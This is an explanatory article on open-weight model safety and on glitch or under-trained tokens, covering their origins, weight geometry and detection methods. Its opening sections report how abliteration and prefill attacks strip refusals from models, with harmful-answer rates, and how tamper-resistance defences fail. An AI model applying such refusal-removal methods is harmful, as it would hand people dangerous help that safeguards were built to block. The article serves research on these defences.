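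Struppek and colleagues compared abliterated models with prefilled ones. With five tries per request, abliterated versions gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests for gpt-oss-120b, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 compare the answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers better in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss, but the abliterated answers better in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen models. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, but it suggests that a developer who blocked one route would leave attackers with another that works about as well.

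### Why the provider's classifiers stay behind

Someone who downloads a model gets none of the classifiers that the provider runs alongside it. A developer could publish a classifier with the weights, but the person running the model decides whether to switch it on. The same goes for usage logs, limits on the number of attempts and bans on abusive accounts.

The difference is large in practice. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas its public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 15 minutes to apply. DeepSeek could add filters to its own API, much as Anthropic trained a new classifier after the Amazon report on Fable 5, but it cannot add them to copies people have already downloaded.

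### Training the weights to resist tampering

If safeguards outside the weights aren't included when the weights are copied, the protection has to be in the weights. One approach is to try to make a model hard to retrain. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), for example, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks make little progress.

The results so far are poor. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that TAR and another such defence, SEAM, had already proved brittle when attackers slightly varied the fine-tuning. The paper also tests abliteration and prefill, which earlier work had not tried on these defences. The designers of these defences assumed that an attacker would have to add the harmful ability by fine-tuning. That assumption is false for a model that learned the dangerous material in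 pretraining and has only learned to refuse requests for it.

Qi and colleagues proposed a simpler protection, a fine-tuning method that limits how much the probabilities of the answer's first few tokens can change. It suits a provider that runs the fine-tuning for its customers. It doesn't protect a downloaded model, because an attacker can choose the fine-tuning method and would leave out the limit.

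Claims of tamper resistance are also hard to compare, because papers use different attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine attacks. Even a single fine-tuning attack has many settings, including the learning rate and the number of steps, so a defence that survives one configuration may fail under another.

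### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The other approach is to keep the model from learning the material at all. An attacker who removes such a model's refusals gains much less, because the model can provide little of that material.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering pretraining data to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Its models appeared to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than was used to test safeguards in earlier studies. The paper describes this comparison as rough because those studies used different models, data and batch sizes. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it receives later, so a capable agent with a search tool might find some of what its developers left out.

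Moonshot applied a partial version of the idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during its later training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering came too late to affect K3's original pretraining.

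Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
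| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain over K3. Developers rarely publish such comparisons, and this one suggests that hacking is hard to filter out. Finding and exploiting a flaw takes the same understanding of code as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at coding. Knowledge about pathogens is probably easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

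Moonshot's stated aim was a modest one, to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The company also argued that open models help defenders, including organisations with old software that rarely gets a security review.

An outside test supports the narrow claim but also shows how little it guarantees. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three new simulated computer networks, and that neither completed the hardest. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so K3.1 Pro did not advance the frontier. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, and about five months later anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability.

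In a joint US and UK evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company that releases open-weight models, uses a stricter test than Moonshot's. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it says that finding a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is important but not enough to justify release. It proposes widening access in stages, moving to the next stage only when evidence from the previous one supports it, because a developer can withdraw a model only until its weights are public.

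## How under-trained tokens arise and what they do to a model

Developers who filter dangerous material out of training data also leave out a good deal of harmless text, such as game logs and lists of usernames. The tokeniser's vocabulary may already include tokens made from that text. The model then has tokens that rarely or never appeared in its training data, and a single one can make the model fail to repeat a word.

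### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across these tokens while working on a method for finding the input most likely to make a model write a chosen word. The method depended on related tokens having similar embeddings, so they examined the embeddings with k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups and gives each group a centre.

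They then looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting a typical member of the group. Instead they kept finding the same few strings, which had nothing to do with the groups, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the start of the first two is part of the token.)

A web search turned up little, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception", and it stalled on most of the other strings. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter exchange from three days before the post, reports that text-davinci-003 also answered "distribute", while text-davinci-002 answered "disperse". The writer used such answers to work out which base model a chatbot was built on.

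Rumbelow and Watkins next tested whether a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions could repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and it repeated most of them without trouble. They gave the few thousand doubtful ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. Of these, 133 were much stranger than the other 241, which were mostly pieces of familiar words. ChatGPT turned the piece "ignty" into "sovereignty", for example, though it could write "ignty" alone after some extra prompting.

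GPT-3 often evaded the request, replying that it couldn't hear the user or wasn't allowed to say the word. Sometimes it spelled out a different word, and sometimes its reply was rude, such as "You're a jerk" in response to "StreamerBot".

The replies also varied when they should not have. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Yet at temperature zero, GPT-3 answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot" about as often as with "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Such errors are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when several have almost the same score.

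The stranger replies were easy to over-interpret. In the comments on Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), one reader presented the tokens to GPT-3 as a coded language and asked how its inventor might describe itself. GPT-3 wrote about a powerful being that was spreading its code across the universe. When the reader sent the same prompt without the tokens, GPT-3 wrote about a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose, so the grandeur came mostly from the question.

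By 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT could repeat the strings. OpenAI had apparently patched it.

### Usernames, game logs and shop code

Rumbelow, Watkins and their readers traced nearly all the strings to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp and several others are the usernames of Reddit users who took part in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. Willison notes that davidjl123, whose username is the source of the token " davidjl", made 163,477 posts there.

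| Source | Examples of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Members of r/counting | " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Adinida" |
| Files from the game *Kerbal Space Program* | " attRot", " srfN" |
| Logs from *Minecraft* and *Rocket League* | "ForgeModLoader", "PsyNetMessage" |
| Code behind web shops | "quickShip", "inventoryQuantity" |
| The mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons* | " Leilan", " Skydragon" |

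Most of these strings occur very often in a few places and hardly anywhere else. OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, has 20,610 files. The shop term "catentry" appears in four of them, and "EStreamFrame", from a software library for the game service Steam, appears in none. Byte-pair encoding counts how often a pair of symbols occurs, regardless of how many documents it occurs in, so a single source that repeats a string many times can be enough to create a token.

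In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced some under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to specific documents, because its developers had published the tokeniser's training data. Several tokens came from a document that repeated a long run of dummy Latin to show that Java allows long variable names. Others, such as "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a kind of Swiss German, came from a file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect.

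Rarity doesn't explain every token on the original list. The list includes ".[", which appears in 20,604 of the OpenWebText files, mostly before references in Wikipedia articles. This may not be a true glitch token, because punctuation tested inside quotation marks can merge with them into a different token.

### From a merge to an unused token

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested a cause in their first post, and later work supports it. The process has three steps:

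1. The developer trains the tokeniser on a body of text in which some string is frequent, so the string becomes a single token.
2. The developer assembles the model's training data from other sources, or filters it more strictly, and the string all but disappears.
3. The model trains on that data. It rarely or never meets the token, so it has little chance to learn what the token means or when to write it.

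The best evidence comes from models that share a tokeniser but not their training data. GPT-NeoX and its tokeniser were both trained on the Pile, while OLMo reuses that tokeniser with different training data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B and 178 in OLMo v1.7. GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokeniser, likewise have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" met Land and Bartolo's strict standard in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

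Matching the data doesn't remove the problem, because merging also leaves behind unused pieces like the "safeguar" that Sennrich and colleagues described. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", a leftover piece of "Infrastructure" in the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. This token appears on its own only in unusual text, and the model fails simple tests on it.

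The choice of merges also affects how many tokens end up under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenisers that learned from the same corpus and shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the last 10% with more pieces of words, and the other with multi-word phrases. The model that used the first tokeniser had far more embeddings resembling those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. The comparison covered only embeddings, so it doesn't show how many of those tokens the model would fail to repeat.

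### What training does to an unused embedding

A model needs a table of token vectors at both ends. The input table holds the embeddings that the model looks up as it reads. At the output, the model compares its final internal state h with a vector u_v for every token v, and the score of v is

z_v = u_v · h

Some models use a single table for both jobs (tied embeddings), while others use two separate tables (untied embeddings). This difference determines what happens to a token that never occurs in training.

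With separate tables, an unused token's input embedding receives no gradient, because it played no part in any prediction. The only thing that can change it is weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights that developers add to keep them small. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each training step multiplies the embedding e by a number just below 1:

e ← (1 − ηλ) e

Suppose η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1. Each step then removes 0.003% of the embedding's length. After 100,000 steps, the fraction left is

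(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

(Here e is the constant 2.718.) The embedding starts as a short random vector and shrinks to 5% of its original length without learning anything. In practice, the learning rate usually falls during training. If it falls linearly to zero, its average is half as large and about 22% of the length remains.

Land and Bartolo found that not every model follows this pattern. OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to its embeddings, and the embeddings of its unused tokens are close to zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay. GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models apply weight decay only to weights that took part in the current training step, so unused embeddings keep roughly their starting length.

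The output vectors are different because every token in the vocabulary competes in every prediction. When v is not the correct next token, the simplest form of gradient descent changes its vector by

−η · p_v · h

where p_v is the probability the model gave to v. An unused token is never correct, so every update pushes its vector away from the current h. All unused tokens therefore drift in much the same direction, away from the average h, until the model almost never writes them. The updates also shrink as p_v approaches zero. They teach the model to avoid the token and nothing about its meaning.

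With tied embeddings, these pushes also change the input embeddings. Unused tokens in such a model end up with very similar embeddings, so the model may have trouble telling them apart.

This helps explain the behaviour of GPT-3. A nearly meaningless vector does little harm in the middle of a paragraph, where the model can make a good guess at what comes next from the surrounding words. But when a user asks the model to repeat a string, the whole answer depends on that vector. The model has to guess the string from the context and then write a token that training has taught it to avoid.

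### Testing the first geometric explanation

Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the strange tokens because they lay near the centres of so many clusters. They found that many of these tokens were among the closest to the centroid, the average position of all 50,257 embeddings. A reader pointed out that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a point near the centroid tends to be a near neighbour of almost every other point, which would explain why the same tokens kept appearing. Rumbelow and Watkins also suspected that closeness to the centroid made a token hard for a model to repeat.

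Their follow-up tested this on three open models. They gave each model three examples of a string being repeated, then one of 85 strange tokens. As a control, they did the same with 100 English words.

| Model | Average distance from the centroid | Distance of one strange token | Strange tokens repeated | English words repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.53 (" externalToEVA") | 21% | 82% |
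| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 (" SolidGoldMagikarp") | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.34 ("rawdownload") | 51% | 98% |

In GPT-2 XL the pattern reverses, and the strange tokens are mostly the ones *furthest* from the centroid. GPT-2 XL still failed on about half of them, so closeness to the centroid cannot be what makes a token fail. Closeness could still make failure more likely, since GPT-2 XL failed less often than the other two models, but three models are too few to establish that. Even in GPT-2 small, four of the 20 tokens furthest from the centroid are on the list of strange tokens, including "inventoryQuantity".

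A second account appeared within days and concerns only writing a token, not reading it. If a token's output vector lies among the others, so that it is a weighted average of them, it can never get the highest score. Write the vector as u_v = Σ a_w u_w, where the sum runs over other tokens and the weights a_w are positive and add up to 1. Then for any h,

u_v · h = Σ a_w (u_w · h) ≤ the highest of the scores u_w · h

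An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at temperature zero the model would never write such an interior token, whatever the prompt.

Random choices of h offer some support. In many tries, 510 of the 50,257 tokens never got the top score, including 85 of the 133 strange ones. With random vectors in place of the real embeddings, every token got the top score at least 16 times. But the other 48 strange tokens did get the top score at least once, so they are not interior points. "rawdownload" in GPT-2 XL is not an interior point either. It is further from the centroid than any other token, so it must get the top score when h points straight from the centroid towards it.

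A looser version of the idea also applies to tokens whose output vectors are not interior points. In GPT-2 small, some tokens' output vectors have a higher dot product with another token's vector than with themselves. If the model's final state points along such a vector, the other token scores higher. Checking for this correctly identified some tokens that GPT-2 small could not write, but in a test case, the model replaced the token with a different word from the one predicted.

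The geometry probably results from how each model was trained. Unused vectors end up together because they receive the same updates, and where they gather depends on the starting values, the weight decay and whether the tables are tied. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the strange embeddings might have stayed near their starting values, and that different starting values might explain the differences between models. None of this explains why ChatGPT produced "distribute".

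### GPT-4 and DeepSeek

OpenAI's next tokeniser, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, introduced new glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found that every OpenAI model before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. A model would output the wrong string and then fail to distinguish it from the right one, or would repeat itself. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 shared 1,827 glitch tokens.

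At least one old name still caused trouble in GPT-4, which read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Willison reports that the string has its own token, number 23282, but that is its number in the GPT-2 vocabulary. GPT-4 uses a different vocabulary, so the number alone doesn't show that the name is a single token there too, though the misreadings suggest it is.

In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* searched the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3, the base for the reasoning model R1. It excluded tokens with non-standard characters, including most Chinese tokens, and asked V3 twice to repeat each of the remaining 70,698. Many of the tokens V3 failed to repeat were pieces of longer words, such as "CHANTABILITY", which V3 completed to "MERCHANTABILITY".

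Other failures had no such obvious source. V3 read "Nameeee" as an arrow, an emoji or the letters "MR". When a question mentioned a person called John Nameeee, V3 changed the name to John McCain or John the Baptist, so the context supplied the meaning that the token lacked. Many other failures involved words in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. V3 sometimes replaced one of them, which means "moderate", with "°C" or "temperature", perhaps because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe climate. The word's embedding evidently held some information about the contexts it appears in, but not enough to identify it.

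R1 sometimes misread glitch tokens as the special marker that ends its reasoning. It then broke off the reasoning and continued in a confused state. This failure is more serious than a misspelt name, because the software uses such markers to separate the reasoning from the answer.

The search probably missed some tokens because it put each string in quotation marks, and a reader found a string that splits into several ordinary tokens inside them. Another reader pointed out that the post does not show whether DeepSeek has more glitch tokens than other models.

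### Reading OpenAI's training data from gpt-oss

GPT-4o introduced another tokeniser. Some of its longer Chinese tokens are phrases from gambling and pornographic websites, which suggests that OpenAI trained the tokeniser on badly filtered web pages. GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models use the same vocabulary, so anyone has been able to look up an embedding for each of these tokens since August 2025.

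About 936 of the gpt-oss embeddings are very short, with lengths around 2. Nearly all belong to reserved markers or to bytes that do not occur in valid text. They are probably short because these tokens never appeared in training and weight decay shrank their embeddings.

Many of the spam phrases have embeddings with lengths of about 200, among the longest in the vocabulary. By the same reasoning, these should be short if the model never saw the phrases. The models can also identify some of them. In a test of about 50 such Chinese tokens, GPT-5 gave the correct language and translation in all four attempts for over a third of the tokens, and in none for about as many. Claude 4, the control, was always right.

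A model cannot translate a token whose embedding has only ever shrunk, so GPT-5's training data must have included at least some of these phrases. They could have come from sources other than pornographic websites, since lists of phrases for content filters also contain them. The models also did better on tokens with more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub (the rank correlation was 0.45), but phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere. The failures are even weaker evidence about the training data, because a phrase may appear there a few times without the model learning to translate it.

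Critics of this analysis objected mainly to its use of embedding length. Length reflects several things, including how often a token occurs and how strongly training adjusts it, and only controlled training runs could separate them. The argument from weight decay also assumes that the input and output tables are separate and that the decay acts on unused embeddings. Anyone can check the first assumption in the published weights, but only OpenAI's account of the training could settle the second. The translation test avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on length.

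It helps to distinguish "glitch" from "under-trained", because a glitch token can be far from untrained. When a user asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". GPT-5 had apparently learned roughly what the token means but could not reproduce its text.

The problem persists in newer open-weight models. Tang and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which a model correctly identifies "fort awesome" as an icon library but mistakes "fortawesome", which is a single token, for a game about building forts.

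### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished document

Tang and colleagues also name GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as current models with glitch tokens, but neither example is convincing. For GPT-6 they cite a user's report of endless repetition, but DeepSeek's models fall into such loops even when the conversation contains no glitch tokens.

The Opus 5 case began in July 2026, when users noticed that the model sometimes answered a nearly empty message with a long invented text. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a message that promised some text below and then ended in a dash. Opus 5 supplied the missing text, often as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The writer first thought that the model was revealing other people's prompts, but then concluded that it was completing the user's message, as a base model would.

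Readers had mixed success reproducing this. One failed more than 30 times in the chat app but succeeded through the API with Opus 5 and Fable. The post reports the same behaviour from Opus 4.8.

The most systematic tests are in a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. Claude ran most of the study, which made 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's API. Three hyphens, which mark a dividing line in the formatting language Markdown, got replies that averaged 1,326 tokens. Two hyphens, which have no such meaning, usually got a polite remark that the message seemed empty. The HTML code for the same dividing line didn't produce the long replies either.

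Some replies began in the middle of a word, which suggested that part of the hidden chat template might be leaking. To test this, the blogger sent the first lines of a web page's settings, ending with the word "post". The replies began with "_id", "_title" or "_categories", turning the user's last word into a longer label such as "post_title". A leaked template could not have fitted the last word so exactly, so the model must have been continuing the document. When the message was an ordinary sentence that stopped mid-word, Opus 5 replied in all 12 tries that it looked cut off.

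The tokens in these messages are among the most common in any training data, and they caused trouble only in certain arrangements, so under-trained embeddings are a very unlikely cause. The behaviour looks more like the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied, in which a model loses track of who wrote which part of the text. The remedy is also different, a short system prompt explaining that the model is chatting with a user. On Anthropic's API, Opus 5 wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 tries with no system prompt, depending on the settings, and in 0 of 24 with this one. A prompt that only called it a helpful assistant made little difference when Opus 5 answered without reasoning first (9 of 12), but reduced the number from 10 of 12 to 1 of 12 when it could reason.

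## How under-trained tokens are found and counted

Strange output alone, like Claude Opus 5's invented documents, is weak evidence that a prompt contains an under-trained token. Researchers also examine the tokeniser and the model's weights to find tokens that were rare or absent in its training data. Land and Bartolo combined these checks with prompting in *Fishing for Magikarp*, and later researchers have used their method as a baseline.

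### Checking the tokeniser

Land and Bartolo first check the tokeniser, without using the model. They convert each token's number into text and run the tokeniser on that text. If the tokeniser returns anything but the original number, they class the token as unreachable, because ordinary text cannot produce it. The usual cause is a configuration error, or a clash between tokens that the tokeniser learned and tokens that the developers added by hand. In the Command R models from Cohere, where both researchers worked, more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens were unreachable, and the weights showed that they were untrained.

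Land and Bartolo also set aside tokens that hold only part of a character. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores most characters outside basic English as two to four bytes. A tokeniser that merges bytes can therefore create a token from only some of a character's bytes, and such a token cannot appear on its own in a test prompt.

A missing token can cause trouble too. StarCoder2's tokeniser has no token for one rare byte, so it substitutes the end-of-text marker when that byte appears in the input.

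### Indicators in the weights

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they look. Training pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in much the same direction, so Land and Bartolo measure how closely each token's vector matches that direction. They start from n tokens that they already know to be unused, such as placeholders that a developer reserved for later, or byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8. The average of these tokens' output vectors is the reference:

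u_ref = (1/n) Σ u_i

They then compute the cosine distance between the reference and the output vector u_v of every token v:

d_v = 1 − (u_v · u_ref) / (|u_v| |u_ref|)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The tokens with the smallest distances are the most likely to be under-trained.

For models with separate input and output embeddings, the researchers rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, |e_v|, which weight decay shrinks towards zero if the token never appears in training. This indicator needs no reference tokens, but it depends on how the developer set the weight decay and the starting values. For models with tied embeddings, the researchers have to use the cosine distance instead.

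A developer training a new model can create the reference tokens on purpose, which is what the dummy tokens in *MUTANT* were for.

Tokens can also form unusual patterns in the output table because they were very common in the training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B that probably stand out for this reason. A general search for odd vectors would confuse such tokens with under-trained ones, but comparing tokens with known unused ones avoids this problem.

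### Prompting the model to write the token

The indicators rank tokens without a natural cut-off, so the third step tests the most suspect 2% of tokens on the model. Land and Bartolo use three very repetitive prompts. One describes a device that echoes its input and gives many examples of it echoing the token. Another gives an example of an answer that repeats the string in question, then asks what the token means. The last repeats the token over and over.

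The model writes three tokens after each prompt, which gives nine chances to produce the right one. The researchers take the highest probability that the token t receives at any of them:

p_max(t) = max over prompts and positions of p(t | prompt and text so far)

The token is confirmed as under-trained if its p_max is below 1%. Ordinary tokens get a high probability under these prompts, so the model can hardly write a token that stays below 1%.

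They validated the method on OLMo v1.7, an open model for which they could get counts of every token in the training data. The indicators correlated strongly with those counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. The researchers then ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens. Of these, 191 fell below 1%, and 175 of the 191 were among the 993 candidates that the ranking had picked out. Testing a fiftieth of the vocabulary had therefore found 92% of the failures. (Their main results list 178 for OLMo, because slightly different indicators give counts from 175 to 179.)

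The test is deliberately strict, so it misses tokens that a model can echo after many examples but mishandles in normal use. It can also confirm a token as under-trained when it is not. The Jamba model was clearly trained on its start-of-text marker, but gave it a probability of about one in a hundred million, presumably because the marker only appears as input. Some models are also so biased toward English that they keep translating a foreign word instead of repeating it.

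### Why the counts differ between models

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, though the numbers varied enormously.

| Model | Tokeniser | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 6.7B | Trained on the model's own data | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 / 999 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from GPT-4's | 556 / 2,540 | 0.4% |
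| Gemma 7B | 256,000 entries | 800 / 5,117 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2B | Same as Gemma 7B | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from GPT-4's | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |

Pythia has so few under-trained tokens because its tokeniser and the model learned from the same data. Suppose a string gets its own token because it occurs 1,000 times in a sample containing 1% of the model's training text. If the sample is representative, the string will occur about 100,000 times in the full text. GPT-J's borrowed vocabulary is almost the same size, but its tokens may be rare in the model's training text, and GPT-J has 14 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens.

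Leftover pieces from merging seem to account for most of the remaining under-trained tokens in Pythia. Land and Bartolo's examples are "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", evidently from "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit".

The tokeniser can't be the only factor in how many under-trained tokens a model has, since Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed ones as Gemma 7B, which uses the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo give 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary as the typical range, but their method tests only 2% of the vocabulary, so it cannot report more than that. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens were confirmed as under-trained, so there were probably more among the tokens it didn't test.

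They advise developers to look for such tokens after a small test run, before the main training begins, and to prepare text the same way for the tokeniser, for training and for use. In GPT-2, even the tab and carriage return characters appear untrained, which suggests that OpenAI removed them from the training text, although users can still type them.

### Searching by clusters and by uncertainty

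*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* introduced GlitchHunter, which searches for glitch tokens without a set of known unused ones. It relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster in embedding space. The program links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests 5% of the tokens in each. It keeps the clusters where the sample contains glitch tokens, builds a new network from them and repeats these steps until it has no more clusters to discard.

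On eight open-weight models, 99.4% of the tokens GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens by the study's definition, and it found 63% of the models' glitch tokens. It took 73 minutes on average, compared with about six hours for testing every token. A simpler method, also tested in the study, was to report every token in the k-means cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space, which is close to Rumbelow and Watkins's first idea. Only 30% of the tokens in that cluster were glitch tokens, and they made up 24% of the total.

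Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for uncertainty instead. They ask the model to repeat a token t, write the opening of its answer for it, and calculate the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H(t) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. GlitchMiner starts from one token c and takes its 32 nearest neighbours. It estimates each neighbour's entropy from the gradient at c:

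H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c)

GCG uses a similar estimate to choose its swaps. Such estimates are accurate only over short distances, so GlitchMiner considers only neighbouring tokens. It tests the eight with the highest estimated entropy and moves to the one whose true entropy is highest.

Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model ranks another token above it on all three of their prompts asking the model to repeat it. The first 2,000 candidates from their method, GlitchMiner, included an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method and 83 for GlitchHunter. GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's method came largely from a few models, especially Llama-2-7B-Chat (532 against 186), and the older method did slightly better on Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues describe the older method as ranking tokens by embedding length. If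 they did this for the Gemma models too, they put that method at a disadvantage, because those models have tied embeddings.

Searching for high entropy can miss tokens that a model gets wrong with confidence, because its entropy is then low. ChatGPT, for example, reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". *GlitchProber* (2024) instead trains a simple classifier on activations from the middle layers, but it needs a sample of known glitch tokens first.

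GlitchQuiz requires only the model's answers. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* as a broader test inspired by how people learn language. Their later study, *GlitchPatch*, applies it by asking the model to repeat a string exactly, spell it character by character and count its characters. GlitchHunter uses the same three tasks to define a glitch token.

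### From under 1% to almost 20%

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on these three tasks, using every token in each model's vocabulary. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three. Glitch tokens made up from 11.9% of the vocabulary for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% for Mistral-7B, far above the 0.1 to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically found.

The counts conflict mostly because the studies define under-trained tokens differently. Three of the studies tested small Llama 3 models with the same vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so their counts are easy to compare.

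| Study | What counts as a failure | Tokens tested | Failures | Share of vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% on all three prompts | 2,540 | 556 | 0.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | Another token ranks first on all three prompts | 2,000 | 1,164 | at least 0.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | One wrong repetition | all | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Wrong repetition or spelling | all | 16,579 | 12.9% |
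| Tang and colleagues | Wrong repetition, spelling or count | all | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The last three rows come from Tang and colleagues' check on how much their definition affects the count. Dropping the letter-counting task removes a quarter of the glitch tokens for this model, and 15 to 29% across the ten models. Repetition failures alone still make up 6.8 to 9.6% of each vocabulary, so letter counting cannot explain most of the difference from Land and Bartolo.

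Testing the whole vocabulary instead of the top 2% doesn't explain the difference either, at least for OLMo, where it raised the count only from 175 to 191. The strictness of the repetition test probably matters much more. Tang and colleagues give the model a plain instruction and count a failure if its single answer differs from the string by even one byte. A model could give the right token a probability of 40% and still fail, but it would easily pass Land and Bartolo's test. Land and Bartolo also noticed that models often drop the space at the start of a token, and they varied their prompts to avoid counting this as a failure. Tang and colleagues also include the character fragments that Land and Bartolo set aside. For these, the model has to list and count raw bytes.

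Prompts greatly affect the count even when the tasks are the same. The GlitchHunter figures imply about 1,000 glitch tokens in Mistral-7B-Instruct, while Tang and colleagues found 6,240. GlitchHunter's prompts included the start of each answer and, for at least some tokens, worked examples, which makes the tasks easier. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model.

### Whether miscounting letters shows under-training

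*The "spelling miracle"*, a blog post about GPT-3, quotes researchers who thought it curious that models learn spelling at all, since word pieces provide "no explicit access to character information during training". The researchers found that models learn more about spelling when the tokeniser splits words in more varied ways. A model could therefore learn little about a token's letters even if the token is common in training.

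Tang and colleagues defend the counting task by pointing out that at least 80 to 88% of the tokens in each vocabulary pass it. They conclude that failures depend largely on the token, and not only on a general weakness at counting. That seems right, but tokens differ in more than how much training they received. Long strings and strings of punctuation are harder to count, however often the model has seen them.

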